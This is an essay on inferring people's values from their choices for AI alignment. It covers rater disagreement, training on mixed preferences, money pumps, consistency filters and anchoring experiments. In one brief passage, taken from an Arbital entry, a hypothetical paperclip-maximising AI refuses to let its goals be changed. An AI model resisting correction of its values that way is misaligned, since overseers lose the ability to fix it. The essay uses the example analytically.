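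Such methods can mistake a minority for poor raters. Suppose ten people answer 100 questions. They hold the same view on 60 and split eight to two on the other 40. A member of the minority who always reports her own view will match the majority view on 60 questions, while a member of the majority who gets one answer in five wrong will match it on 80. The software will give his answers more weight than hers, and each round of the loop can raise the probability it assigns to the majority's view.

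In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) address this by allowing each group of raters its own true answer to each question. The method then lowers its estimate of a rater's reliability when she disagrees with her own group, but not just for disagreeing with the majority. They simulated 150 raters, 80 per cent in one group and 20 per cent in the other, with five answers to each question. Their estimates of the raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true figures, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumed one true answer for everyone.

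Their method requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and it assumes that everyone in a group agrees, so a woman who differs from her own group will still look careless. The observer could instead form groups from the raters' answers, but then he would have to decide whether a cluster of unusual answers reflects a shared view or a shared mistake.

### When the differences are within one person

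One person's record can also combine different preferences, like that of the person who preferred a bicycle on dry days and an umbrella on wet ones. An observer can note the weather, but moods, tiredness and second thoughts are harder to record.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six that came up twice in every session. Depending on the question, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult.

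The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, to see which features of the patients mattered to that person. Some people came to rely on fewer features over time. Others kept much the same model but answered the repeated questions inconsistently. In a third pattern, the importance of different features shifted from session to session. A model trained to predict each person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and fitted models were both stable.

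A man who starts by weighing eight features and ends by looking only at life expectancy may be tired, or he may have worked out what matters to him. His early answers are the better guide to his values in the first case, and his later answers in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How well a single policy can serve everyone

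An observer who can't tell people apart might settle for the policy that is best for them on average. Shirali and colleagues show that standard methods can fail to find that policy. Suppose a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and medium ones only 1, but medium summaries win slightly more than half of their comparisons. Standard training therefore favours medium summaries, although nobody values them highly.

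Anonymous answers provably cannot reveal the ranking of options by average value. If the observer knows that two answers came from the same person, they can estimate how much people's values vary and partly correct for that variation.

An analyst who has an answer from every type of user to every question can recover the average preference exactly by using only the questions on which all types agree. Suppose one type picks salad over a doughnut with odds of 4 to 1, and another picks the doughnut with odds of 2 to 1. Both pick salad with probability 0.8 × 1/3, or 0.27, and both pick the doughnut with probability 0.2 × 2/3, or 0.13, so when they agree, the odds are 2 to 1 for salad. Measured as log odds of picking salad, the two types' preferences are ln 4 and −ln 2. Their sum is ln 2, which is the log odds when they agree and twice their average preference.

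But this wastes most of the data when there are many types. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every method of a common kind, which trains a language model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, has to discard all the disagreements to find the right policy. An observer could instead learn a reward function for each type and average them, but would have to train and store several models. Averaging also assumes that all types are equally reliable, so a careless type will count for less.

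Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value a single policy may lose. They describe standard training as serving a "mythical" user whose values best fit everyone's answers. Their measure, distortion, is the best possible average value divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case. Each person's values run from 0 to 1, and everyone follows the Boltzmann formula with the same coefficient β. If each person answers one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

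(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

With β at 1 this is 1.08, so the best method could achieve 92 per cent of the possible value. With β at 5 it is 2.53, and the guarantee falls to 39 per cent. More reliable answers make the problem worse because people's slips help show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who often slips between two options probably cares little about the difference, while someone who never slips could care a little or a lot.

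An example with β at 5 shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 9.2 per cent of people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0. The remaining people value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.04. Every comparison splits 50 to 50, because the few people with strong preferences balance the many with weak ones. The special option is worth 0.092 on average and each other option 0.036, but nobody could tell from the answers which option is special.

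Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat more than half the time. For the three friends, it would show each film a third of the time. Standard training can do much worse, especially when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's grows only in proportion to β. But Nash learning can guarantee only 39 per cent of the possible value in the example, because it has no more information than the other methods.

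### Keeping several value systems

Other researchers avoid some of this loss by giving up the single policy. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden description of each user and adapt the reward to it. The method in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* treats conflicting groups as separate goals and searches for policies that cannot be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. A third approach, surveyed in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), assumes there are a few hidden types of people and jointly estimates the types and a policy for each.

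In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) present software that groups people around values they can accept. A person's value system records how important each value is to her and how well she thinks each option serves it. The software links people whose value systems are similar enough, and adds or removes links as those systems change. It repeatedly moves each person's system towards those of the people she is linked to, while pulling it back towards her original one, most strongly on the values she considers most important. This continues until each connected group settles on a shared system.

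One study grouped 876 people who had judged energy policies for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The number of groups fell from 45 to 8, 3 and finally 1 as people were assumed to be more willing to compromise. With eight groups, the plan to become the country's supplier of sustainable energy ranked first in one group and last in another, a conflict that a single agreement for everyone would have hidden.

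The researchers set limits on how far participants would compromise based on how much their value systems differed, rather than asking them. They took these value systems from earlier work, which had estimated them from people's choices and stated motives. At the strictest setting, many groups had only one member. Some of these people may have had unusual values, and the software may have estimated others' values wrongly, but the method treats both cases as differences between people.

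### Data that would separate error from difference

A third possible explanation for the canteen's record is that nobody has a preference and people pick at random because they have to pick something. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these explanations, but that asking the same person twice and letting people decline to choose can.

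| What is really happening | One anonymous answer each | The same person asked twice | People may decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers unreliably | Half soup, half salad | Contradicts herself half the time | Half soup, half salad |
| Half always prefer each dish | Half soup, half salad | Never contradicts herself | Half soup, half salad |
| Nobody has a preference | Half soup, half salad | Contradicts herself half the time | Everyone declines |

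The observer should average out the answers in the first case, serve people differently in the second, and ask more questions in the third. For mixtures of error and difference, Saravanan and colleagues give a formula:

lasting difference = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with herself)

When people are evenly split between two options, the result runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for pure difference. If two people disagree half the time and one person contradicts herself 20 per cent of the time when asked the same question again, the result is 0.6. This would happen if half the customers preferred each dish and each customer picked her favourite 89 per cent of the time. Repeating only a sample of the questions can be enough.

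The formula assumes that a person's preferences stay the same and that her second answer does not depend on her first. If she remembers what she said and repeats it, her slips will look like lasting preferences. Keswani and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the order of the features and the side on which each patient appeared. If her preferences change between the two answers, the change will look like noise. The observer should therefore repeat some questions within minutes and others after weeks.

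Repeating a question also cannot expose a mistake that someone makes every time. A woman who always gives in to temptation and chooses a doughnut over a salad will give the same answer twice, and the formula will count her choice as a lasting difference from people who choose the salad. Saravanan and colleagues accept that lasting disagreement need not reflect values that deserve respect.

Asking people for their reasons can help distinguish errors from real differences. In the data behind *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), people labelled posts as hateful or merely offensive and marked the words that justified their label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the marked words was 0.586 for pairs of people who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. Those who disagreed had apparently noticed the same things but differed on what counts as hateful,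 which is evidence against their having misread the posts.

Letting people review their disagreements also helps. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments, gave identical answers for 34 to 82 per cent of the comments, depending on the question. They then corrected their errors and marked cases where different answers could both be right, after which agreement was at least 72 per cent on every question. An observer could likewise show the woman her lunch record and ask whether she stands by her decisions to eat doughnuts.

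## Whether self-consistency shows that values are the right ones

An observer who shows a woman her lunch record can also point out where her choices contradict one another. Researchers who favour self-consistency filters would drop the contradictory choices or give them less weight. This helps her only if the values inferred this way are more likely to be the ones she really holds.

### The case for consistency

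Nobody can satisfy contradictory values in full. Suppose a traveller prefers flight A to flight B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever flight her assistant books, she will prefer another.

She can also lose money. Say the three flights cost the same, changing a booking costs $20, and each of her preferences is worth more than $20 to her. Her assistant has booked B and tries to please her:

1. It pays $20 to change from B to A.
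2. It pays $20 to change from A to C.
3. It pays $20 to change from C to B.

She is now $60 poorer and has the flight she started with. After ten rounds she will have lost $600. Economists call this a money pump, and *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) gives it as a reason to treat consistency as a crucial test of how well people decide.

The pump is a good reason to break the cycle, but it doesn't show which preference to change. Reversing any one of the three stops the losses, and each reversal makes a different flight her favourite. She could also keep all three preferences and stop the losses by following the rule described earlier, never to accept an option that she ranks below one she has already turned down. But her final flight would then depend on which one she booked first. Starting from B, she would pay $20 for A and then refuse C, because she ranks it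 below B. Starting from A, she would end up with C, and starting from C, she would end up with B.

Contradictions can also reveal mistakes that people want to correct. Of the 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed about their bets, nine eventually changed an answer. People may find similar conflicts among their motives. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a website about AI safety, describes someone who thinks he wants to outlaw green shoes out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

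However, contradictory choices are not always mistakes. Choi and colleagues list slips of the hand and crude rules of thumb among the causes, but also changes in something the observer cannot see, such as what the person compares her options with.

Reflection is another reason to expect consistency. People who notice a conflict in their values and have time to think will often try to resolve it, so the values they would endorse in the end should fit together better than their present ones. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a forum post, predicts something similar across people, with a lot of agreement on whether slavery is wrong and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, where people can choose for themselves.

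Some evidence from language models suggests that reasoning increases consistency. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each set ordering versions of an outcome from less to more desirable. They asked models to choose between these and 30 other statements, 20 times for each pair. For example, a model that prefers saving ten people to building a museum should not switch to the museum when twenty people could be saved. The table shows how often three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed all seven statements without a reversal.

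| Version | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every version was more consistent when given time to reason, though larger models were not always more consistent than smaller ones. But the test measured only how consistent the models' choices were with one another, so it cannot show that reasoning improved their values.

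The argument from reflection also doesn't show that a consistent set of values is the right one. Even if the values a woman would endorse on reflection are consistent, an observer could infer consistent values that she would not endorse, just as someone could draw a map of an imaginary city that contains no contradictions.

### Gaps are not contradictions

A person's preferences are inconsistent if no single ranking fits them all, and incomplete if the person has not ranked some of the options against each other. Leaving options unranked is not a contradiction, but a filter that requires a full ranking has to add comparisons the person never made.

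An observer who requires a complete ranking of someone's preferences may have to invent much of it. Suppose someone can rank five seaside holidays and can rank five city breaks, but can't compare the two kinds. There are 252 complete rankings of the ten holidays that agree with all her preferences. In some of them she prefers every beach to every city, and in others every city to every beach. An observer who records one of the 252 as her values has invented every comparison between a beach and a city, which is more than half of the comparisons in the ranking.

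*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post, argues that human moral intuitions give clear answers to some questions, such as whether an AI should kill everyone, but little or no guidance on matters far from the conditions in which they evolved. A great many utility functions therefore fit all the clear answers but differ on the rest.

An observer can easily mistake the lack of a view for a contradiction. If the woman has no view on Lisbon versus a beach but is made to choose, she may pick the beach on Monday and Lisbon on Friday. A filter will treat one of these choices as an error. If she could decline to choose, as Saravanan and colleagues suggest, the observer would see that she has no view.

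Of the filters described earlier, Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves gaps in the ranking. Niplav's search and Aird and Shovelain's landscape fill them automatically, because they place every option above, below or level with every other. An assistant has to book some holiday, as defenders of these two methods could point out, but it can book Lisbon this year without recording that she prefers cities. It then won't use that invented preference to overrule her next year.

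A consistency filter can also remove too much. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* examines the philosopher Sharon Street's view that a person's reasons come from her own judgements. On Street's account, two judgements that conflict openly do not count as real judgements. A woman might think she ought to have the soup instead of the salad, and also the salad instead of the soup. If neither judgement counts, she seems to have no reason to choose either dish, although both are cheap and nourishing. It is more natural to say that she has some reason to eat each dish and has overstated both reasons.

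Street settles many conflicts by favouring the more deeply held judgement. A woman who is allergic to nuts wants a bowl of chilli that contains them, but she also wants a long and healthy life. Her wish to live supports many other things she cares about and is supported by them, so it outweighs her wish for the chilli. This rule is better than counting choices, since she may order chilli every week but plan her retirement only once. To apply it, though, an observer has to know how her values support one another, which a list of her choices doesn't show. The rule also can't settle the conflict between the soup and the salad, because neither judgement is deeply held.

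### Coherent villains and eccentrics

The most familiar objection is that bad values can be perfectly consistent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard discussed an imagined, ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people for fun. If he always chooses the option with more suffering, a utility function that increases with suffering fits all his choices. No one can run a money pump on him, and reflection need not change his mind, because none of his values conflicts with the cruelty.

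Consistent values can also be strange. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he never cares about those he will have on a future Tuesday. He would happily book an agonising operation for next Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post responding to Street, describes a version in which his preferences change at midnight and he regrets the booking. A filter applied to his whole life would detect the conflict between his earlier and later preferences. But if he remained indifferent throughout the operation, his preferences would never conflict and the filter would detect no problem.

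One reply comes from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity. If she is right, Caligula has contradicted himself. But his error would lie in what his values commit him to, and finding it would take a philosophical argument, because filters that look for cycles in choices would not detect it.

Another reply is that few people resemble Caligula. A filter that makes a kind woman's values more consistent starts from kindness, and is unlikely to end in cruelty. This is a reasonable defence of filtering one person's choices, but it is much weaker if the filter compares whole value systems or different people, because single-minded people find consistency easy. The filter would favour a man who cares only about money over a woman who also cares about her children, her health and fairness, because he has no competing values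 to reconcile.

One also cannot rely on a bad value system to repair itself. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he knows he would then kill, and he doesn't want that. An AI that wants only to make paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people, for the same reason. As the AI became more capable, it would correct its mistakes about physics and in poker, since those mistakes hinder it whatever it wants, but it would have no reason to correct its desire for paperclips.

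A commenter on the entry suggests building an AI that defers to what people would endorse on reflection, instead of specifying the right values at the start. The AI would then treat its current values as provisional and have a reason to revise them. Another commenter replies that the AI's model of people could have the same problem. The model could fit everything people approved of during training and still be badly wrong in an unusual case, with no contradiction to reveal the error. Deference is still better than a consistency test, because people can object to a result for reasons other than inconsistency.

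### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

A person's choices may also agree with one another because she remembers the earlier ones. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported experiments that separate how people rank products from how much they will pay for them. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each. Some purchases were real, and a random draw determined which answer counted.

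Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Each student's answers looked consistent with one another, even though an irrelevant number had shifted them all.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A woman might be willing to pay from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she could answer either way. Once she says yes, she has to value the rare bottle at more than $25 to be consistent. If she had said no, she could then have named much lower prices and been just as consistent.

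In another experiment, 90 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would need to hear it again for different lengths of time. Some priced the shortest noise first and others the longest.

| Length of noise | Average price, shortest first | Average price, longest first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
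| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both columns rise steadily, as they should, so an observer who saw only one would find no sign of error. But the order of the questions changed the price of every noise by at least $1.77.

A similar experiment tested whether correcting contradictions removes the effect. The researchers first asked some of 132 people whether they would hear a 30-second noise again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Everyone then priced noises of three lengths, three times each. After each price, a computer asked whether they would accept 5 cents less and whether they would accept 5 cents more. If the answers didn't match the price, it asked them to think again. People who were first asked about 50 cents still wanted 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for the others, and the gap did not close over the nine rounds. They also earned less,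 $1.53 against $2.16, because their higher prices ruled out noises that the others accepted.

Agreement between people did not remove the effect of the starting point either. When 53 students bid against each other in small groups, the bids within each group moved closer together over time, but groups that had started from 10 cents and groups that had started from $1 did not move towards each other. Their average bids for a minute of noise were 67 cents and $2.11, respectively. Yudkowsky hopes to find the right values where people's wishes converge, but people may converge because they had the same starting point.

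These experiments used small amounts of money and mostly students from one university, so the effects may be smaller for things people know and care about. Defenders of consistency can also point out that, in the experiment with 90 students, the irrelevant number changed the price students put on the noise but not its rank in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus or finding that the milk has gone off. Consistent rankings may therefore be a better guide to what people like than consistent prices. But even rankings may not always have a firm basis. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

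### Reasonable steps to an unreasonable end

Removing contradictions one at a time can lead somewhere the person would never have chosen to go. Armstrong illustrates this with a series of imagined future selves, the last of whom wants to destroy all life:

1. He wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. His next self cares about all people impartially, and more about animals than before.
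3. The third sees no reason to favour people over animals, and cares equally about every creature that can feel.
4. The fourth finds the line between feeling and unfeeling creatures arbitrary, so he includes all living things.
5. The fifth notices that viruses blur the line between living and non-living things, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
6. The sixth reflects that anything can be beautiful to someone, and values everything.
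7. The seventh cannot bear that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and preserve the objects that remain.

Several of these steps remove a distinction that looks arbitrary, which is what a search for more consistent principles encourages. Armstrong doesn't claim that reflection must end this way, but he argues that wanting to become a better person gives him no reason to trust what that person will want several steps later. If the final values conflicted sharply with his present ones, he would favour his present ones.

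Commenters on the post, *mahatma armstrong ceved to death*, challenge this. One finds the fifth step circular, since it amounts to valuing whatever is valuable, and expects a more intelligent self to notice this. Another compares Armstrong to an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because women might be next. That man's present values are the problem, and deferring to them would preserve his prejudice.

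So the person needs some way to accept growth and refuse corruption. One suggestion is to let the values move only two or three steps from where they are now, with the option of changing the limit later. Another is to have the person's original self hear the final self's case and decide whether he agrees, but then the AI has to tell honest persuasion from brainwashing. A third commenter imagines the AI asking the person which step was the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. The person isn't clever enough to answer and asks for more intelligence, and the AI then asks which ways of increasing it are safe.

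The best suggestion draws on reflective equilibrium, the process philosophers usually recommend, in which general principles and particular judgements are both revised until they fit. In Armstrong's story, by contrast, his ordinary attachments keep changing to fit his wish to be altruistic. Under reflective equilibrium, a person can drop a principle if it implies that rocks matter more than animals. The commenter who draws this contrast expects less to change overall, because there are more ways to remove each conflict. But a person could still become consistent with different values, depending on what he hears along the way. Another commenter points out that a hundred heartwarming stories might make him care more about others, while a hundred stories of people behaving badly might make him care less.

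### What filters throw away

Some conflicts between choices are not errors. Suppose a father has one free afternoon a week. Over a year he takes his son to football 27 times and his daughter to swimming 25 times. A filter that selects the largest consistent set of choices keeps the 27 football trips, drops the 25 swimming trips, and ranks football above swimming. An assistant that followed this ranking would take his son out every week and leave his daughter at home.

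The observer can avoid this mistake by treating the whole year as the option, since the father consistently prefers to share his time. But the observer has to know that fairness matters here and did not matter when the man was choosing between brands of tea. As with the last apple in the basket, the observer can't tell from the choices alone which description is right.

Sometimes a person may do better to leave a conflict unresolved. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, by which they mean unresolved inconsistent desires, can be appropriate. A woman offered work abroad may want to go and also want to stay near her dying father. She has to choose, but if she stopped wanting to stay, she would have lost something she was right to care about. A filter for decisions can pick one course without harm, but if she takes the job and a filter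 for values deletes her wish to stay, the assistant won't suggest booking her a flight home when her father gets worse.

A filter that looks only at behaviour has the opposite weakness, in that it can let everything through. If the observer accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanation, on which a person values doing whatever she does, even the traveller with cyclic preferences is consistent. She simply likes taking A when the alternative is B, and taking C when the alternative is A. To find a contradiction, the observer must first assume that A is worth the same to her whatever else is on offer.

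Even with that assumption, a consistency filter cannot rule out the mirror-image explanation described earlier, in which a mother hates the children she protects, because a consistent ranking remains consistent when reversed.

### Whose values a filter on people would discount

Proposals to give consistent people more weight raise a question of fairness. Choi and colleagues measured consistency in 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions online, dividing points between two accounts. The rate of exchange between the accounts changed with each decision, so giving up one point in one account might add two to the other. The computer then picked one decision and one of its two accounts at random, and paid the person €0.25 for each point in that account.

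The researchers scored each person with Afriat's index, on which 1 means no contradictions. The average was 0.881, and it varied between groups:

| More consistent group | Less consistent group | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people | Older people | 0.051 |
| Higher income | Lower income | 0.033 |
| More education | Less education | 0.026 |
| Men | Women | 0.024 |

In the main analysis of 517 households, those where the person who managed the money scored one standard deviation higher on consistency also had about 18 per cent more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other differences. Adding further controls changed this difference little. The researchers conclude that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions, though some of it might also come from practice, since people with savings make more choices of this kind.

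A rule that weighted votes by these scores would therefore shift influence towards people who are younger, richer, better educated and male. The shift would be small on average but could change close results. If 51 older people with scores of 0.855 voted against 49 younger people with scores of 0.906, the older group's votes would add up to 43.6 and the younger group's to 44.4, so the minority would win. A strict cut-off could shift influence further by excluding everyone below a certain score.

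The experiment tests how well people pursue a goal, not whether the goal deserves to count. This matters even if the gaps reflect ability, so that the rule would favour good decisions and not a social group, as its defenders might argue. Someone who divides points clumsily may have clear views about how her town should care for the elderly. The results also suggest that consistency and preferences can be largely separate. People's consistency scores were almost unrelated to their willingness to take risks, with a correlation of 0.113. Favouring consistent people would therefore have changed the group's average view on risk very little, so it would have brought little benefit to offset the unfairness.

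The link between consistency and wealth is a better reason to help people who choose inconsistently than to discount them. If contradictory choices cost people money, many of them would presumably like an adviser who points out the contradictions.

### Consistency as one kind of evidence

An observer can use consistency as evidence without making it a filter. Suppose he has 100 equally likely accounts of a woman's values, only one of which is right, and he is sure that the right one is consistent. If 49 of the wrong accounts are also consistent, each consistent account has a 1 in 50 chance of being right. If only 3 of the wrong accounts are consistent, the chance is 1 in 4. He learns more from the test when more of the wrong accounts fail it, but few will fail, because even Caligula's values pass.

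He should also allow that the right account may contain a real conflict. If he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of that, he should expect a strict filter to reject the right account one time in five. He can avoid this by counting inconsistency against an account without excluding it.

Consistency is more useful alongside other standards. Choi and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for a good decision, and give the example of someone who always puts all her points into the same account, which earns a perfect consistency score. If the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, and she can have 50 points in that account or 100 in the other, she gives up a half chance of 100 points for a half chance of 50. Of the 1,182 people, 29 chose almost entirely in this way.

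To catch such mistakes, the researchers added a mirror image of each decision, with the two accounts' prices and points swapped. Since a coin toss decides which account pays, a sensible person should treat the two versions alike. The woman's real choice shows that she prefers 50 points in the first account to 50 in the second, and the mirror image shows the reverse, so she contradicts herself. Adding the mirror images lowered the average score from 0.881 to 0.733. But the test works only because everyone agrees that more money is better than less at the same odds. For choices about family or politics, the observer would need another standard that the person accepts.

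Ajayi and colleagues likewise propose two separate conditions for trusting an agent, human or AI. Its values should be coherent, so that others can predict what it will do in new situations. They should also be reasonable, meaning within the range a society with many outlooks can accept. Caligula's values would be coherent but not reasonable.

The safest response to a contradiction is to ask about it. An assistant could tell the traveller that it can't satisfy all three of her preferences about flights, and ask whether one was a mistake, whether her plans have changed, or whether she has no firm view. Each answer calls for a different response, but a filter would treat all three as mistakes. Asking also has a limit. In the experiments on noise, the figure that people had first heard still influenced their prices after a computer had asked them to fix their contradictions, so the assistant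 should avoid suggesting a number.

### Evidence that would decide between these uses

Researchers could test filters by collecting contradictory choices from people about things that matter to them, such as work, money and care for relatives. Each filter would predict which choice a person will take back. The researchers would then show her the contradiction and ask a week later what she makes of it. A random guess would be right one time in three for a cycle of three preferences, so a filter that did much better would deserve some trust, at least for decisions of that kind. Researchers would also learn from the answers how many contradictions are mistakes and how many are changes of mind, gaps or conflicts that people want to keep.

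The experiment should vary people's starting points by changing the order of the questions or the examples they see first. If their values moved closer together as they removed contradictions, consistency would be evidence of values they held before the questions. If each group became consistent around its own starting point, as the students did with the noise, consistency would be much weaker evidence. The experiment could then use Ajayi and colleagues' sets of seven statements to test whether the corrected values hold up in cases that people had not considered.

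Weighting people by their consistency needs a further test. Researchers could help the least consistent people resolve their contradictions, then check whether their views on the issue had changed. If their views had moved towards those of the more consistent people, the lower weight would have roughly corrected for error. Otherwise, it would have reduced their influence just because they did badly on a test.
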